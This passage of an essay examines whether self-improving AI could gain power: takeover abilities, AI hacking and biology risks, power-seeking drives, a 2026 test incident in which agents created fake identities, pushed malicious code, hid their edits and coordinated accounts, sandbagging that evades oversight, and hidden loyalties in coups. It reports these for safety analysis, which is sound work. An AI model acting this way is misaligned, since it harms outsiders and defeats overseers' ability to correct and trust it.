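Cunningham and colleagues admit that the two kinds of capability can't be cleanly separated. They think a narrow acceleration would probably also cover other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. That makes the narrow case less reassuring, because breaking into a computer is also a programming task with a clear result. A system that had improved rapidly only at easily checked work would probably be very good at hacking, even if it were mediocre at biology and poor at diplomacy.

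### Bostrom's strategic abilities

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains what each would be for. Mathematics, experimental science and resource allocation would supply some of them much more readily than others:

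| Strategic ability | Use in gaining power | What the three skills would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more capable | most of it |
| Hacking | stealing money and hardware, escaping control | much of it, since attacks are quick to test |
| Technology research | weapons, surveillance, space transport | the designs, but not the factories |
| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on other aims | good investments, but not customers or legal rights |
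| Strategy | reaching distant goals despite opposition | planning, but little knowledge of opponents |
| Social manipulation | winning support, escaping control | very little |

Persuasion is the clearest gap between these skills and power over the world. An AI cannot prove that an argument will convince a particular minister, and it cannot try a thousand versions on her to see which works. Brilliant scientists are often unpersuasive. But a language model may learn persuasion from the enormous amount of human conversation it has read. Hundreds of millions of people also use chatbots, which gives developers plenty of feedback on what people like to hear.

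Bostrom also thought that an AI with only some of these abilities could use them to acquire the rest. A system that was excellent at AI research, for example, might build itself social skills. But it would still need good data on how people respond, which it could not get by thinking alone.

He counts an AI's ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation put together. An AI could be better than every human expert and still fall well short of this. For example, the best hacker in the world would still face many thousands of security engineers, most of them with capable AI systems of their own.

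The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed Bostrom's inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size separated humans from other apes and gave them control of the planet. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before it without any such effect. A supercomputer might therefore have no great power over humans, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no great power over it. One member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but very little of our power, most of which came from knowledge that later generations accumulated. This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with power, but it is less reassuring about language models, which start with most of that written knowledge and can use the tools it made possible.

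An AI might be dangerous without having all six abilities or being superhuman at persuasion. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, assumes that self-improvement and advanced nanotechnology are impossible and that AI can manipulate people only as well as the best human con artist. It concludes that an AI with great speed, a perfect memory and better long-term planning would still be dangerous if someone had given it a harmful goal. The danger depends as much on the AI's surroundings as on its skill. The same AI could do very little in the Amazon jungle or seventeenth-century London, but it becomes dangerous in a society where almost anyone can rent computing power and where people deal with one another through messages, voice calls and video that an AI can fake.

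### How far above human experts skill can go

How much power an AI gets from being superhuman depends on whether the important tasks are more like arithmetic or noughts and crosses. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago and kept getting faster for decades. But any careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no intelligence can do better.

Long-range weather forecasting has a limit that intelligence cannot remove. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend forecasts by only about 20 days. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than today's. The real limit is probably even stricter, because the atmosphere's smallest disturbances grow fastest. A better forecaster could make better use of the measurements, but more precise ones require more instruments.

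Predicting one person's choices has a different limit, which is the information available. Suppose a man buys lunch at the same café four days in five, and otherwise some unforeseen event sends him elsewhere. A colleague who always guesses the café is right 80 percent of the time, and an AI with the same information can't do better. An AI that could read his messages might foresee some of those events, but its advantage would then come from access that the man or his phone company could deny it.

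Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, used research on human experts to ask how far their performance could be surpassed. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become much better than beginners with experience, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. Such improvement seems to require both learnable regularities in the field and quick, clear feedback. An intelligence analyst, for example, may never find out whether a judgement was right.

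AI has advanced fastest under the same conditions. Sotala expected this in 2016, and his forecast looks good ten years later. He named mathematics and software security among the fields that an AI could master largely from existing material, without much contact with the outside world, but thought physics would probably need new experiments.

He also argued that people are not close to the limits of prediction even in politics, where long-range forecasting had looked hopeless. His main evidence was a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, beat professional analysts who had access to secret information. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead.

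The tournament used Brier scores, in which 0 is perfect and always answering "fifty-fifty" scores 0.5. In the first year superforecasters averaged 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 65 percent. The others averaged 0.37, which corresponds to 57 percent. In the second year superforecasters reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81 percent, although the questions were different and could have been easier.

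According to research that Sotala cites, people can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will unfold. One professor used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of communism. His main error was expecting the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. An AI could include the government's willingness to close factories and hundreds of other factors. But the gain might be smaller than Sotala hoped, because the AI would have to estimate how strongly each factor acts, and errors in hundreds of estimates can add up.

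Limits on prediction would prevent an AI from making a plan for world takeover that foresees every contingency, but Sotala argues that it would not need one. A chess master cannot calculate a win from the first move, but beats a beginner by responding better to each new position. Sotala concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. However, he relies mainly on the lack of proof that it would take longer, which is a weak reason to expect a takeover that fast. He also does not consider other AI systems that might detect and resist the attempt.

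The economist Noah Smith takes nearly the opposite view of human judgement in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He thinks people may already be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from very little data, forming intuitions and communicating them. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like an ordinary clever person when discussing where to have lunch. If so, AI might surpass people mostly in speed, memory and calculation, as computers always have.

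Smith could be right about choosing lunch, where a perfect choice is only slightly better than a good one. It is harder to believe that people are near the maximum at choosing research directions or predicting a rival's response, because individuals differ so much at both. His view also doesn't rule out an AI takeover. He points out that humans took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better short-term memories, so an AI could take over while being no better than humans at some tasks.

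If the ceiling on judgement is high, Conitzer's third level becomes possible. He suggests that an alien with no feel for ordinary mechanics might learn to predict every experiment about falling and rolling objects and still never think of the wheel. People might be in that position with quantum physics, able to calculate any result without seeing what the physics makes possible. An AI that could see this would invent things that nobody had thought to forbid. No result from 2026 shows this happening. The AI proofs that mathematicians struggle to read are very long, but that doesn't show that they use concepts beyond human reach.

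### Evidence from computer security

After a series of hacking incidents in 2026, Conitzer considers it undeniable that AI poses a significant risk to computer security. People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the AI and how much to those who instructed it and gave it access.

More than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled.

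Defenders can run the same AI on their own programs before attackers do. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) by Krebs on Security. Smaller organisations have had more trouble keeping up. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Someone still has to write each repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. As long as finding flaws is faster than fixing them, better AI may help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

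In cryptography, mathematical skill can turn into power without any manufacturing. The RSA system protects messages and digital signatures with a large number made by multiplying two primes, and its security depends on how hard it is to recover those primes. In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in older RSA systems with 1,024-bit keys after only weeks of research. One gets around some older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Security agencies have advised against keys of this length for more than a decade, so the practical damage is probably limited to equipment that nobody has updated. The speed of the discovery is more worrying, because cryptographers had already studied RSA for almost half a century.

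Another result made people safer. American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet, contain numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model traced the numbers in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. That makes a secret weakness much less likely.

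Together, these cases are good evidence for premise 4 at Conitzer's first level. Skills closely related to those that improve AI already give whoever has them an advantage over other people's computers. The size and duration of this advantage depend on how quickly defenders can use the same skills.

### Evidence from biology

Biology is a harder test because it requires work with physical materials as well as knowledge. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

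AI gave beginners no large advantage in that trial, though it could have given them a moderate one. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Knowing the correct procedure doesn't give someone steady hands or the experience to notice that a culture is failing.

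Developers have since become more worried about newer models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The higher threshold covers help with new kinds. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, which succeeded Opus 5.5 at the top of the range, was still below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden large improvement.

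These judgements rest mostly on what models know and can plan, so they don't contradict Hong's trial, which tested what beginners could do. An expert with a well-equipped laboratory already has practical skill and might gain more from an AI's knowledge than a novice does. Automation could also supply some of the practical skill that novices lack. Smith describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, and it cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. The same arrangement could make medicines cheaper, but it could also help people who want to cause harm and have so far lacked the skill to do so.

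The ability to help cause a terrible epidemic would not by itself enable an AI to destroy humanity or rule it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people are widely scattered and would adapt, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and recover would all fail. A weapon that kills many people may also be of little use to an AI that still depends on human workers for its electricity.

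### The pace of factories, laws and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the view that the world outside the laboratory determines how quickly AI's effects arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that people should think of AI as a technology, whose effects arrive through adoption, rather than as a separate species with a will of its own. They do not mean that those effects will be small, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable either.

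A new technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. In slides about the essay, Narayanan gives the example of programming, where researchers first produced language models, companies then turned them into code editors, and some individuals began to build simple apps with them. The last stage, in which people reorganise their lives or work around the technology, has barely begun. A gain at the first stage may take years to reach the last, because companies must build products, workers must learn new habits and regulators must approve risky uses. In another of Narayanan's examples, reported by O'Reilly, OpenAI said that fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day.

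Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that people's control over nature comes much more from tools and institutions than from raw intelligence, and that an AI's power would likewise depend on what people connected it to.

Their position on self-improvement has shifted a little. In the interview that O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan said that its arrival would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. He was more careful by July 2026, when he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at a large machine-learning conference, that the framework is correct unless there is some future discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. He still maintained that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he restated the case on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't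 Power* (2026), arguing that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a guide.

The argument is persuasive for uses of AI that need many people's consent. A hospital that wants to let AI prescribe drugs has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Favaro and Clark expect slow institutions to set the pace of change for most people. But a thief can use AI to break into the hospital's records without anyone's approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Slow adoption therefore delays many of AI's benefits without delaying all of its dangers, and it may leave defenders with older tools than attackers have.

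The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the opposing view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Evidence about slow adoption bears mainly on the last claim. A company could have a superhuman system for years while most hospitals, courts and farms still worked much as they do now.

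### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument depends more on the number of AI researchers than on how brilliant each one is.

According to a 2025 estimate, the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. Together these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. If there were 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, at that rate they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in less than a year and a half. At fivefold growth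 a year, it would take just under three years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments and equipment are slow and scarce. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which is a thousand times the higher requirement.

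Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally in research and combine like the harmonic mean, so that neither can easily replace the other. Without more experiments, even unlimited thinking would only double the speed of research. A century of progress would still take 50 years, however many AI researchers worked on it. Ten times as many experiments would raise the limit to 20 times the present speed, and the same progress could take five years. The outcome therefore depends much more on experiments than on the exact number of AI researchers.

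MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. With so much thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments, each more useful than a typical one today. Laboratories could also run more experiments in parallel, first with human workers and later with robots. These measures would all help, but much less with drugs or materials that take years to show their effects.

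They also note that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field. The decade might contain a century of progress even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology advanced enough. This is a fair point about total progress, but it is weaker as an argument about power. A century of new theorems might change very little outside universities, just as the AI proofs of autumn 2026 have so far done little for AI itself. The risk of takeover depends on which fields speed up, and weapons, robotics and chip-making all require physical tests.

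MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow, but see this as a danger. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have ended in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If technology sped up while courts and parliaments worked at their present pace, governments would face several such decisions at once and have little time to learn from mistakes.

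### From computers to factories

An AI at Conitzer's second level would need to control physical production. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this could grow into an "industrial explosion". Robots would mine materials, make parts, and assemble more robots, factories and power stations. Each addition would help to build the next, and a shortage of human labour would no longer hold growth back. Prices could fall steeply as output rose, as they did for solar power, which became more than 200 times cheaper per watt between 1976 and 2025 while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold.

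Robots were a long way from this in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose models to that of an extremely drunk person. Researchers have since begun to automate the work of improving robots. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE, software from the chip company NVIDIA that puts real robots through the same cycle of experiments that AI agents use on code. He calls it a crude form of self-improvement. Each round still takes much longer than a test of a computer program, because when a robot drops a cup, someone or something has to pick the cup up before the robot can try again.

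Smith would bet that AI could already defeat humanity if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for producing AI. He admits he could be wrong, and the bet is hard to assess because two of the three would be enormous changes. The list is still useful because people can watch for robots and automated chip factories far more easily than they can measure intelligence. No country's supply chain for advanced chips runs without human workers.

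MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the industrial explosion to start fairly gradually for the same reason, because people would have to build the first capable robots. But an AI could influence factories before those robots existed, by designing the machines and directing the people who make them. Those people might cooperate because it paid or deceived them, or because their employers had put it in charge.

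## Goals, misuse and human checks

An AI that can design a vaccine can probably also help design a pathogen, and its skill does not determine which it will work on. Premise 5 allows for two ways skill could lead to harm. The AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, or it could do what its user wants when the user wants something terrible. Either way, the harm also depends on whether other people notice in time and can still stop it.

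### Why most aims call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only aim is to play chess well. He argued that if it can plan far enough ahead, it will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to get more computing power and money, since both would improve its chess. The robot doesn't need a desire for power to behave this way, because more resources and less interference help with almost any aim. Systems with very different aims therefore have reasons to behave alike.

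Other reasons can outweigh these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that resources and continued operation may be useful to an AI, but stresses that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power. The difficulty of the task also matters a great deal. Suppose an AI has a 99 percent chance of finishing a job honestly. Stealing computing power would raise this to 99.5 percent if undetected, but a 5 percent risk that someone notices and shuts the AI down would reduce its overall chance to about 94.5 percent. If the job is so hard that the honest chance is 1 percent, and undetected theft would raise it to 20 percent, then stealing still improves the overall chance to 10 percent even when the risk of discovery is 50 percent.

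Bensinger bases his argument on very hard tasks. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. The task requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. People would also be obstacles to a plan that gathered resources and removed threats, because they use resources it could use and might build a rival AI. On this view, the danger lies in the plan, so an AI that only wrote plans for people to carry out would also be unsafe.

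The weak point in this argument is the random choice of plan. Developers train models on human writing and then reward behaviour that people approve of, so a model's plan for curing a disease tends to look like something a research hospital might propose. Bensinger anticipated this objection and replied that a system can model people without being like them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. He expected a system capable of superhuman science to search for plans in a way quite unlike human thinking. The disagreement is therefore about whether human-like habits survive when a model is trained to succeed at tasks that no human can do, and an argument about random plans cannot settle that.

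A commenter on the forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* gave another reason for doubt, arguing that evolution strongly favoured people who could make long-term plans to accumulate power and dominate others, while AI training may not favour this at all. That is probably true of most training. But developers do reward models for finishing difficult tasks, and a model could learn from this to keep going after every permitted method has failed.

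### The July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found some of the best evidence on this by accident. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a routine test of hacking skill, in which AI agents had to solve challenges such as finding protected data on a simulated network. The testers gave the agents real internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test.

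In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

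This is a small example of what Omohundro predicted. The agents acquired accounts, identities and help, and one tried to hide what it had done. Nobody had asked them to do any of this. The difficulty of the task seems to have contributed. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But in some runs, agents went beyond it even when they had everything they needed.

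Other details favour the view that trained models often accept limits. The great majority of runs went as intended, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they thought alignment training made that instruction unnecessary. Models also differed a lot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The agents seem to have sought accounts and allies only to complete the task, a much narrower aim than controlling the world.

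A mistaken belief that its targets were part of the simulation does not fully explain Mythos 5's attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by recreating the challenge. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

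Newer Claude models attacked less often in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising tests more often. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it comes from better training, but it may not if the models are recognising tests.

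Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as severe. Such incidents therefore seem rare, but the total of 481 million makes them look rarer than they are. About 98 percent of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them probably could not have harmed outsiders.

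### How much safety depends on limited skill

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The rating rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic's knowledge. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophe.

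Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version of the report also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

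The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, but its reasoning matters more to the argument about self-improvement than its rating does. If models are safe mainly because they are not yet skilled enough to do great harm, each gain in skill makes them less safe unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Compounding would leave less time to improve them. Ord adds that recursive self-improvement could let a single misaligned AI corrupt all later systems, because it would help build them.

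### An obedient AI and its owner

An AI that obeyed its user perfectly could still be dangerous. In 2011, Karnofsky described a reporting tool that has no aims of its own and only recommends actions that serve its user's goal. He argued in emails with Tallinn that the first "reckless and unethical" person to turn on such a tool would probably win control of the world, whether or not the tool ever modified itself. Research on making AI friendly wouldn't help, because that person wouldn't use it. Karnofsky thought the tool would be safe if its owner had good intentions and let other people limit the owner's power.

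Tallinn doubted that the AI would remain only a tool. Somebody could connect it to a simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and then carried out the answer. In his example, the program queried it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Even a well-meaning owner could cause a disaster by wording a request badly. Rival owners would also want their systems to spend as little time as possible waiting for people. The same pressure is visible in 2026, as companies compete to sell agents that work for hours unsupervised.

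At the present rate of progress, a week's lead would give a developer very little advantage, though Karnofsky thought it would be plenty. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer a week ahead has models that can complete tasks only about 4 percent longer than its rival's can. Progress would have to be about 17 times as fast for a week's lead to equal a full doubling. The danger from a first owner therefore depends heavily on premise 3, unless that owner starts with a much longer lead.

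Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined how a small group could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the parliament building. If AI could replace these people, a small group would no longer need their consent. A head of government or a company might do this openly, with an AI workforce that obeyed only that person. A developer might instead hide a loyalty to one person in systems that the army or government then relied on. Self-improvement would make a hidden loyalty more dangerous, because an AI could pass it on to its successors. A group might also gain power through sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

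No AI can yet replace an army, and several companies have models of similar strength, so a coup of this kind is not imminent. The remedies conflict, which makes such a coup harder to prevent. Giving many institutions access to the best models makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, but the people in charge of the training might be the ones plotting it. A model that can refuse its owner's orders may also refuse legitimate attempts to correct it.

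### What people can check when the AI knows more

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so an AI does not escape human control merely by becoming more expert than people. How much easier depends on the kind of work. Formal proofs are the easiest to check, because a computer checks the proof and people only have to confirm that it checked the right theorem. The theorem's statement may fit on a page even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

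People can check an experiment by repeating it, but that may take as much time and computing power as the original. This is manageable for a half-hour training run, but most developers could repeat only a small sample of three-month runs. Suppose an AI reports 100 results and has faked five of them. If people repeat ten results chosen at random, they have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one fake. They would have to repeat half the results to raise that chance to 97 percent. Even an exact repetition doesn't show that the experiment measured the right thing.

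Decisions about priorities are the hardest to check, because nobody sees what the rejected options would have achieved. Suppose 30 percent of the experiments an AI chooses would succeed if it did its best, but it deliberately chooses slightly worse ones and only 25 percent succeed. Even if its overseers knew the 30 percent figure, they would need results from about 500 experiments to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. In practice, they would not know that figure. In its report, Anthropic calls this kind of threat "diffuse sandbagging" (sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability) and argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

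Experts can still see some of AI models' mistakes. METR (June 2026) gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's staff could recognize these errors because they were better judges of research than the model. But *TASTE* suggests that good judges often disagree, so an overseer who overrules a model may sometimes be wrong. Models' reasoning is also becoming harder for people to observe.

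Conitzer compares the overseer to a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail after an AI has labelled the person "high-risk". The judge is free to disagree, but might never do so. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar situation, he argues, people would find it very hard to resist a superhuman AI making a case about an even more capable one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how, without a coup or any other sudden disaster, institutions could hand over more and more decisions until people had permanently lost the means to take them back, perhaps while remaining healthy and rich. But people may instead delegate decisions while keeping both the right and the practical ability to replace the system.

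### Giving safety research to AI

One proposed answer is to have AI do the alignment research, since it could keep pace with other AI. Chen and colleagues' agents did this successfully for some failures in small models, but people had already identified those failures and written tests for them. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated several of the safety failures in leading models over the past two years.

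Conitzer thinks people should get some help from AI in safety research, but that fully automating it is "a contradiction in terms". Suppose a developer starts a self-improving AI together with an AI safety researcher, and people then have no further role. The combined system is either aligned with humanity at that moment or it is not. Building the safety researcher is therefore people's last piece of alignment work, and they would have to do it well without understanding the situations it would face. An AI that could simulate people perfectly might be an exception, since it could keep consulting the simulations, but nobody can build one, and an imperfect simulation would be part of what needed aligning. Conitzer grants that automated safety research would be better than nothing if somebody were going to start a self-improving AI anyway.

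His objection is strong against handing over all the work at once, but weaker against a gradual approach in which people test each new system before letting it work on the next. But testing takes time, and a developer that stops to test may fear falling behind rivals that don't.

### Whether to start when a rival may

Conitzer analyses this fear as a game between two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it. Each process that starts also causes expected damage of r to both players. If the risks add up, one player's payoffs are:

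| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, starting changes the player's payoff by 1 − r, so starting is the better choice whenever r is below 1. But when r is above one half, both players would be better off if neither started than if both did. Conitzer works through three values of r. At r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. At r = 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, to which people often compare the AI race. At r = 3/2, starting leaves even the player who does it worse off, so neither should start.

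The risks might not add up, however. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger to the first. With r = 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Hold back | −3/2 | 0 |

Now the player should hold back if the rival does, but may as well start if the rival starts, because the danger then exists anyway and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions, but that this one is closer to the argument people give for going ahead.

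Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, yet it would be crazy for both to light them. His best explanation for why they might both do so is habit. They have always lit tiny candles without trouble, and now the shops sell only very large ones. AI companies have similarly become used to everyone pushing ahead.

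In the table, starting a race always gives −1/2, while holding back gives −3/2 times the probability that the rival starts. A player should therefore start if it thinks that probability is above one in three. In general the threshold is 1 − 1/r, so at r = 10 it is 90 percent. Greater danger makes restraint easier if both sides recognise the danger. A player that believes r is 1/4 will start whatever its rival does, so disagreement about the risk could be a bigger obstacle to restraint than mistrust.

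The game leaves out the fear of being left behind by a rival. If that lowers a player's payoff by an extra 1, the threshold at r = 3/2 falls from one in three to one in five.

### Proposed restraints

Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement, which could come from law, industry practice or a company's own policy. They include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise each month, pauses at set levels of capability and bans on certain approaches. He also proposes that leading laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks that a computer can grade. Reporting would slow nobody down and could show that the loop was getting faster. But the times would not show how much each round achieved, and companies may object to publishing them, judging by Anthropic's redactions to METR's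 autumn assessment. Confidential reports to a government would partly address that objection.

A speed limit would do more, because it would give people time to test each system and learn from its faults before a much better one arrived. But it would be hard to enforce month by month, because Claude has recently gained roughly one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the margin of error for a single model can be several points. A yearly limit would be easier to measure, but a company could go far beyond it before the year ended.

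Thresholds let a company continue until its own measurements show a problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published this in November, almost four months after that date, Anthropic had more capable models. An earlier METR review (May 2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. A threshold is useful because it makes a company say in advance what would worry it. But the same company chooses the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and can change it, as Anthropic did in August.

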